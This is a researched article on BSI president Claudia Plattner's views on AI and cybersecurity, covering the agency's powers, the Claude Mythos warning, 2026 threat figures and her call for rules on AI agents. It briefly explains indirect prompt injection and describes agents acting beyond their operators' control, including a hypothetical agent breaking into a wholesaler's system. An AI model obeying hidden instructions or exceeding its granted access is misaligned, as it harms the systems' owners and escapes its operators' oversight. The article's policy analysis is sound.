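# Claudia Plattner's public positions on AI and cybersecurity as president of Germany's BSI

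## Who Claudia Plattner is and what the BSI does

Claudia Plattner is a German mathematician and IT manager. On 1 July 2023 she became head of the Federal Office for Information Security, known by its German initials as the BSI. The agency, founded in 1991 and based in Bonn, is responsible for cybersecurity at national level and employs more than 1,700 people. Its job is to protect the computer systems of the federal government first and then, with weaker tools, those of everyone else in the country. A good part of that work now concerns artificial intelligence, which Plattner discusses publicly. In 2025 she was at the centre of a dispute over Germany's dependence on foreign technology. In April 2026 she warned about Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and in October 2026 she criticised the AI companies.

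People listen to her because of the office she holds, so it helps to know what the office can actually do.

### The agency and its powers

The BSI grew out of the cipher department of Germany's foreign intelligence service. Today it is neither an intelligence service nor a police force, and the federal criminal police lead on cybercrime. The current § 1 of the BSI Act, reproduced in LexMea's *BSI-Gesetz* (2025), makes the BSI a federal authority under the Interior Ministry and the central body for information security at national level, and requires it to work from scientific and technical findings. That requirement is in some tension with the BSI's place under a ministry, since ministries have political reasons for what they want the public to hear and when.

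Parliament rewrote the Act in 2025 to carry out NIS-2, the European Union's directive on the security of networks in important sectors. The Bundestag passed the government's draft with changes on 13 November 2025, and the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025) sets out those changes. The new law lists 29 tasks for the BSI, which defends the federal networks, tests and certifies products, develops security standards, collects reports of flaws and attacks, and advises and warns federal bodies, the German states, manufacturers and the public.

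Plattner's strongest powers are over the federal administration. The BSI can inspect federal communications technology and demand documents. After consulting the security officer of the ministry concerned, it can instruct a federal body to fix problems found in an inspection. During a security incident, it can order any measures needed to end the incident. It also sets minimum standards. The Bundestag made one set of standards binding on all federal bodies, with exceptions for the armed forces and for the Foreign Office's systems abroad. The draft law would have held the Chancellery and the ministries to a fuller set than other federal bodies.

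The Act gives these powers to the agency and rarely mentions the president in person. One minor exception is that only she or her deputy can order staff to restore the identities behind pseudonymised log data from federal networks. More importantly, since the reform, the head of the BSI has also been the federal government's coordinator for information security, who draws up security programmes for the administration and oversees how ministries carry them out. Plattner answers to the Digital Ministry in that role, while the BSI as a whole stays under the Interior Ministry. She may also report directly to the responsible Bundestag committees every six months.

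The BSI has less power over private companies, and much of it depends on something having gone wrong. The agency can order telecoms providers to redirect traffic from infected machines or to send out a command that removes a specific piece of malware. If a badly secured digital service puts many users at serious risk, the BSI can order the provider to fix the problem. It can demand cooperation from a manufacturer whose product plays a part in a significant incident. It can also examine IT products on the market and require technical details from the maker. A company that ignores such orders risks a fine. Firms in sectors such as energy and health also have standing duties, including reporting serious attacks to the BSI within 24 hours.

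Beyond that, Plattner's main instrument is publicity. The BSI can recommend security measures and particular products, and it can warn the public about a product by name if there are sufficient signs of danger. It must normally tell the manufacturer in good time before issuing such a warning. It must also correct errors publicly and take the warning down after six months unless the danger persists. Nobody has to obey a warning, but it can reduce a company's sales. According to heise's *BSI may criticize security concept as "conspicuous"*, the Cologne Administrative Court decided on 2 December 2025 that companies can block such a publication in advance only in extreme exceptional cases.

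The Interior Ministry, not the BSI, makes the decisions with the largest political consequences. In consultation with other ministries, it can forbid the operator of a power grid or a hospital to use a critical component from an untrustworthy manufacturer. It can also stop the BSI from issuing a security certificate if overriding public interests weigh against it. The BSI helps the states with their own systems only if they ask. None of the powers described above allows the BSI to license AI models. The AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, is a separate law that divides work among authorities in its own way. When Plattner says that an AI developer ought to do something, she is usually making a recommendation.

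The BSI's remit may change again under a 2026 government bill, published by the Bundestag, that would let the agency look for preparations for attacks and, alongside the federal police, stop large attacks in progress.

### Plattner's path to the office

Plattner studied mathematics at the Technical University of Darmstadt and took a master's degree in applied mathematics at Tulane University in the United States. Her official BSI biography credits her with more than 20 years in IT posts. She was chief information officer at DB Systel, the IT subsidiary of the railway company Deutsche Bahn, and then director general for information systems at the European Central Bank. She had spent her career running large IT systems rather than working in security research or the civil service. In 2023, members of the conservative opposition criticized this background and asked why the ministry called her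 an outstanding cybersecurity expert. The government replied that it had chosen her for her IT security expertise and her management experience at the bank.

The post was vacant because the Interior Ministry had removed her predecessor, Arne Schönbohm, after allegations whose central claim turned out to be untrue. Schönbohm had co-founded the association Cyber-Sicherheitsrat Deutschland in 2012 and chaired it until he moved to the BSI in 2016. On 7 October 2022 the satirical programme *ZDF Magazin Royale*, on public television, linked him through the association to Protelion, a software firm whose Russian parent company was founded by a former KGB man. It suggested that Schönbohm had knowingly been in contact with Russian intelligence. On 18 October the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred him from his duties, saying the allegations had lastingly damaged public trust in him. On 1 January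 2023 the ministry moved him to the head of the federal academy for public administration. The programme had left out that Protelion joined the association only in 2020, four years after Schönbohm had gone. It had also criticised his appearance at the association's anniversary in September 2022. The Bundesregierung's *Abberufung und Versetzung des früheren Präsidenten des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit* confirms that the ministry had approved the appearance beforehand, though not the text of his speech. In April 2023 the ministry announced that the accusations were unfounded and that there would be no disciplinary proceedings. Schönbohm sued both the broadcaster and the ministry. In December 2024 a Munich court banned four of the broadcaster's statements but allowed the claim that he was a danger to German cybersecurity, as an opinion with some basis in his lack of distance from the association.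 Early in 2025 the Cologne Administrative Court dismissed his claim against the ministry, but found "much to suggest" that the ministry had not protected him enough, according to heise's *Ex-BSI chief Schönbohm fails with lawsuit against Federal Ministry of Interior*. The appeal judgment of 16 June 2026, OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag wegen Berichterstattung über angebliche Kontakte zu russischen Geheimdienstkreisen* (2026), upheld the ban, refused him compensation and found no sign of the alleged contact with Russian intelligence. In August the Bundesregierung (2026) conceded that its inquiries had still been open when Faeser barred him, but it plans no compensation and maintains that the step was not a punishment and required no fault on his part.

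The ministry first spoke with Plattner on 23 November 2022 and did not advertise the post. Her appointment became public in February 2023, two months before the ministry cleared her predecessor. None of this reflects on Plattner, but she took over an agency whose last president had lost his job over a television programme, and journalists at her inauguration in Bonn asked how independent she would be.

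In The Record's *Germany's new cyber chief to 'intensify and focus' work shaping European rules*, Plattner joked, "Trust me, I will be heard," then admitted that the BSI's independence was "an ongoing discussion" and said she wanted the agency always to be able to "put facts on the table". She said a question can look like a cube that is blue from the cyber side and some other colour from another side, and that it is the ministry's privilege and responsibility to put the whole picture together. So she claimed a right to state the technical facts in public, but not to have the final say on policy.

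Her main aim on taking office was to work through European rules. "There is no point in trying to do cyber within one nation," she told the journalists, adding that the real levers were at the European level. This makes sense because the BSI has few powers over manufacturers and its recommendations are not binding, whereas security requirements in European law apply to everyone who wants to sell in the single market. At home she calls her plans "Cybernation Deutschland", a programme and slogan urging government, business and society to raise the country's security together. It has no legal force. She was still using the name in March 2026, as the title of a keynote announced in ATHENE's *Claudia Plattner* (2026).

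### What the BSI does about AI

Plattner often uses the terms "vulnerability" and "exploit". A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The BSI Act defines it more exactly as a property of a product or service that third parties can use to gain access against the will of the person entitled to it, or to influence how the product or service works. An exploit is the code or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. For example, if a login page crashes when someone enters a password of ten thousand characters, and the crash leaves the machine open to commands, the page's failure to check the length is the vulnerability. The program that sends the right ten thousand characters is the exploit. A flaw can exist in a product for years before anyone writes an exploit for it, and defenders rely on that delay.

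Generative AI produces text, code, images, sound or video. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools and other computer systems, with little human direction. For example, a generative model might draft a convincing email to an accountant, while an agent might find the accountant's address, send the email, read the reply and try the password in it.

In Plattner (2024), in *Herausforderungen der Künstlichen Intelligenz im Kontext der Cybersicherheitsentwicklung*, a slide presentation of 19 April 2024, the BSI president set out how her agency divides up its work on AI. Four strands are technical:

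- Using AI to improve security, in preventing, detecting and responding to attacks. A program might learn what normal traffic in an office network looks like and raise an alarm when a printer starts sending files abroad at night.
- Securing AI systems themselves. Someone can hide an instruction in a web page or an email so that an AI assistant reading it obeys the attacker and not its user. The trade calls this indirect prompt injection.
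- Setting standards, which means developing criteria, methods and tools for testing whether an AI system is secure and trustworthy. An example would be an agreed test of how often a camera system misreads a road sign that has stickers on it.
- Tracking attacks made with AI and developing countermeasures. Plattner's own example was ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals data for ransom, where coding assistants speed up the writing of the program and lower the knowledge a criminal needs.

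She added a fifth, consumer protection, which covers using AI safely in consumer products and helping people judge such products for themselves.

The second and fourth strands are easy to confuse, and the difference matters for reading her later statements. The second concerns attacks on AI systems, while the fourth concerns attackers using AI as a tool. A company can do very well on the second and badly on the fourth if its model can't be hijacked but writes exploits for anyone who asks.

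Plattner also listed difficulties in the presentation, two of which have grown since. She named critical dependence on software and hardware suppliers from outside the EU, a year before the public dispute over that subject, and a shortage of specialists, which limits what an agency of the BSI's size can test for itself. On her slide, she described attackers' use of AI as no longer a topic for the future.

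### Her words and the agency's

Plattner's views reach the public in several forms, which provide different kinds of evidence. Interview remarks are the closest to what she herself thinks, especially when the question is unwelcome, as the one about independence was. But they are short, the journalist chooses the questions and which passages to print, and a comparison like the blue cube is too imprecise to establish an exact policy. German newspapers also commonly let interviewees approve their quotations before printing, so a press office may have reviewed a sentence that looks spontaneous. A remark about a dangerous product is not in itself a formal warning under the BSI Act, and need not have gone through the checks that such a warning requires.

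The BSI's annual report on the state of IT security in Germany is written by many people and covers a fixed period, and outsiders can check its figures against other data. It is better evidence of the agency's official positions than of its president's own beliefs, except where she signs a foreword. Her 2024 slides fall between a personal statement and an agency document, since she put her name to them but they describe how the agency divides its work.

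The BSI sent parliament a written statement, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Innenausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages am 13.10.2025* (2025), three days before a hearing on the new BSI Act. The statement is deliberate, ranking the agency's demands by urgency and giving reasons for each. It carries the BSI's name, not Plattner's. It is also advocacy by an interested party, because the agency was asking for more power, including a federal security role for its own president.

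The BSI wanted a single set of standards for all federal bodies and the role of coordinator, and it got both. It complained that it could give orders only to telecoms providers with more than 100,000 customers, and the Bundestag removed that threshold. The BSI wanted to be legally required to pass every reported vulnerability to the manufacturer, because people who find flaws often fear that it might withhold them. The Bundestag wrote that duty into the Act for flaws that are not yet public. The agency also asked for a guarantee that its supervising ministry could not give it instructions in this work, but the amended section on reporting flaws does not include one.

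That omission is relevant to everything the BSI publishes. During the Schönbohm affair, the ministry took over the agency's press work on the matter, saying it wanted a uniform line. The ministry could do so again, so the BSI's silence on a question about AI is weak evidence that its president has no opinion on it.

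## The April 2026 warning about Claude Mythos and what AI changes for attackers and defenders

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and writes exploits for them, and announced that it would not release the model to the public. According to the company, Mythos had already found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed, including some in every major operating system and every web browser. heise online reported in *Anthropic AI Mythos* that, according to Anthropic, the model was also much better than earlier ones at turning a flaw into a working exploit, sometimes by combining several flaws in one attack.

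Anthropic instead gave Mythos to selected companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies were to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own products before criminals obtained a comparable model. The value of this head start depends on how long other developers take to catch up.

Financial authorities reacted first. On the day of the announcement, the US treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in the chiefs of the largest American banks. In Germany, the financial regulator BaFin told firms to prepare to quickly fix newly discovered flaws, according to The Star's *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026).

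Plattner told the news agency dpa that she expected "upheavals in dealing with security vulnerabilities". She said the technology, taken to its logical conclusion, could leave no unknown classic software vulnerabilities in the medium term. Attackers would then have to find other ways in, which she called a "paradigm shift". She asked whether and for how long such tools would be available on the open market. She also assumed that criminals and hostile states would soon have the same capabilities, which in her view raised questions of both security and European sovereignty.

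This warning is odd because half of it is good news. An agency like the BSI would want a world without unknown software flaws. But for the prediction to come true, somebody has to run the model over all the code in use, including the software in old factory controllers whose makers have gone out of business, and programmers have to add new flaws more slowly than the model finds them. Plattner also spoke only of *unknown* flaws. Attackers can still exploit known flaws that nobody has patched, and there are many of these in Germany.

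### What the warning rested on

The BSI had not tested Mythos, as Plattner herself said. *Germany's cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (dpa, 2026) reported that her agency had learned how the model works in personal discussions with its developers. Her main source was therefore the company that had built the model and had a commercial interest in people finding it impressive. She did not hide this, and her wording ("expects", "could") was suitably careful, but in April she could not have known from her own agency's work whether the claims were true.

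Britain's AI Security Institute, which had direct access to Mythos, provided better evidence. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2606290046*, a lobbying paper in the Bundestag's register, summarises one of its tests, a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, and it did so in three of ten attempts. A company whose staff are watching is harder to attack than a simulation, but an attacker can tolerate failing seven times out of ten if trying again takes only some computing time. The result supports Plattner's view that the model was a real step up, but has no bearing on her larger prediction about the end of unknown flaws.

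Heise online's *Anthropic* reports that of eight European agencies Politico asked, only the BSI had been in contact with Anthropic, and it had no access to the model either. In June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) named ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, as the first EU body due to receive Mythos. ENISA confirmed the talks but was still negotiating the terms, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic also extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

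The BSI does not appear to have announced any access of its own since then, but the question has become somewhat less urgent. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted model of the same class, but withdrew it within days on the orders of the US government, according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic zieht öffentlicher Mythos-KI den Stecker* (2026). The withdrawal was temporary, and by December the public could use a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. The BSI can presumably test that model as an ordinary customer, with whatever safeguards Anthropic has built in.

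### What Plattner expected from AI before Mythos

When Plattner presented her first annual report in 2023, ransomware was the biggest threat and the situation was "tense", according to B2B Cyber Security. She also called for faster action to reduce the risks of AI. A year later the situation was still tense, but MyBusinessFuture's *BSI Report* (2026) describes a fairly hopeful press conference in November 2024, at which she and the interior minister said the state, business and society were becoming more resilient.

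Her fullest early account of AI dates from February 2024, when she joined a panel titled "HackGPT?" at the Munich Security Conference. BSI published her remarks in *Claudia Plattner discussed with security experts the risks associated with hybrid threats* (2024). She said attackers could use AI to exploit a new vulnerability "in a matter of days or even hours", so defence had to become as fast. She warned that people could trick language models into revealing sensitive information, and advised organisations to store only what was necessary in such tools. She also wanted more experts who understand AI.

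Around the same time, her colleague Raphael Zimmer, who built up the BSI's unit for AI security, described the risks as forged texts and manipulated chatbots. In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Schlüssel für mehr Cybersicherheit in der Digitalisierung*, he did not discuss models that find vulnerabilities. Plattner did mention them in a 2024 interview with the IT company Bechtle, saying they could help both attackers and defenders.

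So the idea was not new to her in 2026, but AI could now do more of the work. In the Munich account, someone discovers a flaw, the news gets out, and AI helps attackers exploit it sooner. A model like Mythos also finds the flaw itself and can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which removes much of the delay that defenders rely on. By August 2026, the BSI and Germany's domestic intelligence service jointly expected more powerful models to worsen the threat, as reported in *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026).

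### The annual report of November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the BSI published its annual report for July 2025 to June 2026 and raised its assessment from "tense" to "tense to critical", citing developments in AI and the growth of attacks that exploit vulnerabilities. At the launch Plattner said the disruption caused by "high-performance, agentic AI" had set new standards (Knauth 2026, *Alltagsgeräte im Visier*).

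Most of the figures below come from BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026). The figures for the impact score, all attacks and the time to exploitation come from *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), an article by the e-mail provider mailbox, which has a commercial interest in security but gives a more detailed breakdown.

| Measure | July 2025 to June 2026, compared with the year before |
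|---|---|
| BSI Cyber Index | average of 170 points, up 50% |
| Attack surface score | up 117% |
| Impact score | up by a third |
| All attacks | up 9% |
| Attacks that exploit vulnerabilities | up 48% |
| Scans for vulnerable systems | up 57% |
| New vulnerabilities | up 35%, to about 160 a day |
| New malware variants sent by e-mail | down 20% |
| Average time until attackers exploit a newly published flaw | 25 days, down from 53; eight days in the second quarter of 2026 |

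The eight-day figure made headlines, often without the detail that it covers a single quarter. Knauth mistakenly gives the 48% figure as the rise in attacks of all kinds, which was only 9%. Attackers mainly changed their methods that year, moving from sending malicious attachments to breaking in through flaws in systems connected to the internet.

The BSI's new Cyber Index is easy to overinterpret. *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland 2026* (2026) divides IT security into five dimensions: threat, attack surface, attacks, resilience and damage. For example, when a malicious program (the threat) meets a web server (the attack surface), the result is an attack. Whether the attack does damage, such as a data leak, depends on resilience, for instance on whether somebody has installed the latest updates. The index so far combines scores for only attack surface, attacks and damage. Each score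 sets the 2024 level at 100, so a count that has doubled since then stands at 200.

The index leaves out resilience, which is a pity because Plattner had said a year earlier that the effectiveness of countermeasures should become measurable, according to mgm technology partners' *BSI IT Status Report 2025*. Better defences can lower the index only indirectly, by leaving fewer systems open or reducing the damage.

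The three scores also moved very differently. When the index peaked at 238 points in the second quarter of 2026, the attack surface score was about 350, three and a half times its 2024 level, and the impact score was 226. If the BSI uses a simple average of the three, the attack score must have been about 138. In that case, the peak came mostly from the larger attack surface and the greater damage attacks did, and the number of attacks contributed rather little.

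### How much of the rise is due to AI

Deutschlandfunk's *Nutzung von Künstlicher Intelligenz verschärft Gefahr durch Cyberangriffe* (2026) stated without qualification that the misuse of AI had made the danger markedly worse. The BSI's own summary is more mixed. It states as fact that AI agents "proved to be a high-performance component of the attack infrastructure", but when it connects AI to a particular number, it tends to describe what AI can or will do. For example, after reporting the 57% rise in scans, it forecasts that advanced AI "will significantly accelerate this development".

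The BSI illustrates the rise in scanning with data from a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers and records what they do. Such data do not normally show whether a scan came from a person, an ordinary script of the kind criminals have used for decades, or an AI agent.

Some of the rise clearly has causes other than AI. The BSI reports about 75,400 infected systems a day to internet providers, 89% more than a year earlier, and 88% of them are Android devices, largely cheap TV boxes and similar gadgets. Some leave the factory with the malware already installed, which requires no AI. The agency also notes that much larger ransom payments in individual cases noticeably affected the index. It cites a forecast that Germany will have about a fifth more connected devices by the end of 2026, and new vulnerabilities rose by 35%. Neither increase comes close to the 117% for the attack surface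 score, so a lot must depend on how the BSI decides that a system is open to attack.

The trend also began before Mythos. In the 2025 report, exploitation was already up 38% and the number of new vulnerabilities up 24%, compared with 48% and 35% in 2026. Mythos was publicly known for only the last twelve weeks of the period covered by the 2026 figures, and Anthropic had given it to defenders.

The best evidence for Plattner's reading is the time to exploitation, which fell from 53 days to eight in about a year. The gradual growth of the internet can't easily explain such a fast drop, which is what one would expect if attackers had acquired tools that write exploits. The drop was also steepest in the spring of 2026, when models had become much better at this. But a few flaws that attackers exploited immediately could also have lowered a quarterly average. Attackers can also find a flaw by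 comparing the code before and after a patch, so a campaign to fix thousands of flaws could itself lead to faster attacks. AI probably did speed up exploitation, but the BSI has not measured by how much, and the 50% rise in the index does not measure this.

Surveys of victims do not help much here, because a company that has lost data can rarely tell whether a person or an AI wrote the exploit. *Angriffe auf die deutsche Wirtschaft* (2026), a survey by the German digital industry association Bitkom, puts the annual damage from data theft, espionage and sabotage at more than 211 billion euros, three quarters of it from cyberattacks, and describes a growing role for AI.

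### AI as a tool for defenders

Plattner, who has never treated AI only as a danger, told Bechtle that AI was raising the stakes between attackers and defenders but that "with a strong and agile response, we can keep it a level playing field".

Her first example was the BSI's own situation room, where AI searches large amounts of data for a few anomalies that a person then examines. A large network might record ten million events a day, twenty of them caused by an intruder. No team can read ten million events, but a program that flags one in ten thousand leaves a thousand, which a few analysts can check. This works only if the intruder's events are among the thousand, and an attacker who behaves like a normal employee may not stand out. For that reason, Plattner leaves the decision to a human.

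She also expects AI to write more secure code and to find flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. Defenders have some advantages in finding and fixing flaws, because a manufacturer has the source code, can search it before the product goes on sale, and can fix a flaw for all its customers at once. Glasswing applies the same idea to products already on the market.

However, a manufacturer's fix protects nobody until the user installs it, so the speed of patching decides who benefits. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look. A company that installs updates every 30 days will take between zero and 30 days to patch a flaw that becomes public on a random day. If attackers need 53 days to exploit the flaw, the company always patches in time. If they need 25, it patches too late in about one case in six, and if they need eight, in nearly three out of four. Real attackers are less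 regular than this and never exploit most flaws, but the example shows how a sensible routine can become dangerous as attackers get faster. Better AI for finding flaws may even hurt such a company, since it leads to more published patches, each of which gives attackers a chance to exploit a flaw before the company installs the fix.

By October 2026, half a year after Plattner had predicted that such capabilities would spread, other companies' models were finding old and serious flaws. Researchers had used OpenAI and Google models to find two critical flaws, both more than ten years old, in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Details leaked before the official update on 21 October, and according to mailbox, thousands of attempted attacks followed within hours. Many operators, including hospitals and local authorities, took their servers offline as a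 precaution.

### Why she keeps returning to basic protection

In early December 2026, two weeks after a report that dealt heavily with AI, Plattner complained that German companies, public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure were neglecting basic protection, according to *BSI beklagt Defizite beim Basisschutz vor Cyberangriffen* (2026). This is an old theme of hers. When the 2025 report described late patching and badly configured servers, she pointed out that any institution or person reachable over the internet was potentially at risk, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Cybersecurity Remains Vulnerable, BSI Warns*.

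Figures on German servers and users support her view. At the end of October 2025, Germany had roughly 33,000 Exchange e-mail servers openly reachable from the internet, and 92% of them ran outdated versions. Among private citizens, 46% use secure passwords and 40% use two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. About one in ten falls victim to cybercrime each year. Plattner wants simpler advice for private citizens and would also like schools to teach it, according to osna.fm's *Authorities Call for Urgent Public Safety and Education*.

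Her argument holds whether or not AI caused the rise in the index. Outdated servers were already easy targets for teenagers with downloaded scripts before AI agents could attack them. The BSI cannot control which models Anthropic or anyone else releases, but every organisation can update its own servers. If the BSI is right that organisations significantly overestimate their resilience, many of them do not know they are vulnerable.

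But basic protection has limits, and AI makes them more important. An update can't close a flaw the manufacturer doesn't know about, and the BSI expects attackers to rely mainly on such flaws, known as zero-days, in future. Backups, separate networks and fewer systems exposed to the internet still help, because they limit what an intruder can reach or destroy. A careful buyer can do little about a TV box that arrives with malware on it. Manufacturers and lawmakers are responsible for problems like that, and Plattner does not hold users solely responsible for security. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026) reports that in October she had accused AI providers of a lax attitude to security.

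The opposition Greens also fault the government. On the day the annual report came out, two of their MPs replied in GRÜN DIGITAL's *BSI-Bericht mahnt* (2026) that the situation had long been critical and that the government was close to a "total failure" on IT security. They criticised overdue laws, missing regulations on critical infrastructure and the government's refusal to amend the constitution to strengthen the BSI. They also wrote that the government was granting powers to strike back at attackers when it should be helping smaller firms protect themselves. They thanked Plattner and her staff for their work.

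One of the opposition MPs' complaints bears directly on Mythos. They object that Germany still has no "vulnerability management", by which they mean rules for what the state does with flaws it learns about. The BSI must now report unpublished flaws to the manufacturer, but that duty does not bind the police or the intelligence services, which may want to keep a flaw secret so they can use it themselves. Keeping a flaw secret has always carried the risk that someone else will find it, and that risk grows once criminals and foreign intelligence services can use a model to search the same code.

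## The October 2026 criticism of AI companies and the rules Plattner wants

In an interview with *Der Spiegel*, which news agencies reported on 22 October 2026, Plattner accused the leading AI companies of paying far too little attention to the security of their systems. She said they lacked the commitment and seriousness to prevent the problems, and that this applied to "all large providers, in the US as in China", according to Unternehmen-Heute's *BSI kritisiert KI-Anbieter für laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit*. She argued that because AI was their product, they had to stop it from carrying out uncontrolled attacks; otherwise, questions of liability might arise. She wanted regulation that went beyond voluntary commitments and promises to be a bit more careful.

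She was speaking after a series of incidents in which AI agents had acted outside their operators' control. In August, n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026) described one such agent, from OpenAI.

Plattner's accusation is very broad. In her reported remarks, she did not distinguish between companies, although Anthropic had held back Mythos in April and she mentioned no comparable sacrifice by others. She also spoke of "security" in general, though her complaint was mainly about attacks by AI systems, and a company that protects its own systems well can still sell an agent that breaks into other people's.

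Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had also demanded more security from AI companies at the end of September, according to *Wildberger fordert mehr Sicherheit von KI-Unternehmen* (2026). Plattner answers to him in her role as federal security coordinator.

### The case for voluntary commitments

According to Dornig (2026), in *Amerikanische KI-Chefs plädieren für gebremste Entwicklung*, large American AI companies had already said they were ready to slow development after the shock of the hacking attacks by AI. The White House accord of September 2026 also relied on voluntary commitments. Plattner mentions neither in her reported remarks, so it is unclear whether she meant these, older promises or the industry's habits in general.

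There is a decent case for commitments of this kind. A company can change its own rules in a week, while the EU took until 2024 to adopt the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot. A company also knows what a new model can do months before any regulator does, and its promise can apply in every country where it sells the model. Anthropic, for example, withheld Mythos from the public although no law required it to, and no outside authority could have known in time that there was anything to withhold.

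But Anthropic's restraint did not bind anyone else, and within about six months researchers were finding serious old flaws with other companies' models. A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Voluntary commitments do little for outsiders either. If an agent breaks into a firm's network, the firm usually can't sue over a promise the developer made to the American government, so Plattner's point about liability seems right even if the companies have mostly behaved well.

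### What her four questions would settle

Plattner said the usual political instruments were not enough and the rules had to start with the technology. She wanted the rules to establish what kind of AI an agent is, who owns it, who gave it its task and what it may do. She also wanted some body to check that people follow them.

Plattner's reported remarks don't include a technical design. The obvious one would be a digital credential that an AI agent has to present when it connects to someone else's system.

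Suppose an AI agent logs in to a machine parts wholesaler's system over the weekend through a forgotten test account and copies its customer prices. Today, the wholesaler might find only the address of a rented server in its log. It would know much more if Plattner's rules were in force and the agent's operator had obeyed them.

The credential would name the model and its version. The wholesaler would then know that an agent had got in, and the developer could check whether the same version had done this elsewhere. However, it is hard to predict a model's behaviour from its name, because the behaviour also depends on the tools and instructions the operator has given it.

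The wholesaler then looks up the owner, finds a market research firm in Lyon, and can telephone someone there who can switch the agent off. But ownership is complicated, because one company developed the model, another owns the server and the research firm runs the agent. When Plattner tells manufacturers that AI is their product, she means the developer, whereas a register of owners would list the firm in Lyon. A law would have to divide liability between these companies, which is probably the hardest part of her proposal to negotiate.

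The firm's records show that an employee asked the agent to find out what German wholesalers charge for ball bearings. Nobody told it to break in. German criminal law punishes spying on data only if a person acted intentionally, so the agent may have broken in without anyone committing a crime. The records don't show whether the employee was careless or the developer sold a badly controlled product. They can also mislead, because if the agent had followed an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a web page, the attacker would not appear in them.

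The question of what an agent may do is the most useful of the four, because software can enforce the answer before the agent acts. If the research firm in Lyon had allowed its agent only to read public pages, a filter outside the model could have blocked the login. But people buy agents so that they don't have to spell out every step. "Find out the prices" is a natural instruction, but it doesn't define what the agent may do to get them. The firm also has no right to let anyone into the wholesaler's system, so the wholesaler needs a way to state its own rules for visiting agents.

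All this works only if the operator obeys the rules. A criminal gang can download a model, run it on its own machines and give it a stolen credential or none. Hostile states have even less reason to register their agents. *KI und hybride Bedrohungen 2.0*, a March 2026 policy brief from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), argued that autonomous agents undermine the existing ways of attributing an act to somebody. It described such agents as easy to build and strategically attractive for long operations.

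Plattner's rules could still hinder such people. Once nearly all legitimate agents identify themselves, a company can turn away the ones that don't. An agent posing as a human customer would avoid this check, though. The only sure way to prevent that would be to make human customers identify themselves too, and everyone would lose some privacy.

So Plattner's four questions would help much more with uncontrolled agents than with deliberate misuse of AI. She said that restless times lay ahead, and she expects neither problem to fade quickly.

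### What European law already requires

Plattner's insistence that AI is the companies' product is close to the principle of secure by design, under which manufacturers build security into a product from the start instead of leaving it to the user. For example, a manufacturer following this principle would give each router its own random password, rather than set the password to "admin" and include a leaflet advising the customer to change it.

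The security standard an AI agent should meet is harder to define. Programmers write a router's software and can read it, but a language model learns its behaviour from data, and nobody can inspect it and list everything it might do. Much of an agent's security therefore has to come from ordinary software around the model that limits which files and network addresses the agent can reach.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's law on the security of products with digital elements, makes a version of this principle compulsory. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Most of these duties apply only from December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively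 exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours.

This would not have helped the wholesaler much, because the Act is mainly about flaws that let attackers into a product. The agent from Lyon was itself the intruder and may have had no such flaw. The Act also leaves out most pure online services, and many customers use the large models through such services.

The AI Act comes closer. It sorts uses of AI into risk categories and adds transparency and labelling duties, according to Euro Security's *Germany establishes centre of excellence for AI security*. High-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications, must be accurate, robust and protected against manipulation. Under separate rules, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's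 recitals list offensive cyber capabilities among the risks to consider. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

So the large providers were already subject to more than voluntary commitments in Europe when Plattner gave her interview. Her complaint makes more sense as a demand for rules that fit agents. The AI Act often requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but no general rule in it requires an agent to show another computer who owns it and who gave it its task.

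Europe has only partly addressed liability. Under a revised directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and its manufacturer is liable for damage from defects even if it was not at fault. But only private individuals can claim under the directive, so the wholesaler would have to rely on other law and would usually need to prove negligence. In 2025 the Commission also dropped its plan for a separate directive on AI liability. If Plattner wants manufacturers to pay when their agents damage companies, liability is the area where lawmakers have the most left to do.

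### The BSI's part in the German law

Germany needed its own law to decide which authorities would apply the AI Act. BSI gave its view of the bill in *Stellungnahme des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik zur öffentlichen Anhörung* (2026), a written statement for a hearing of the Bundestag's digital committee on 23 March.

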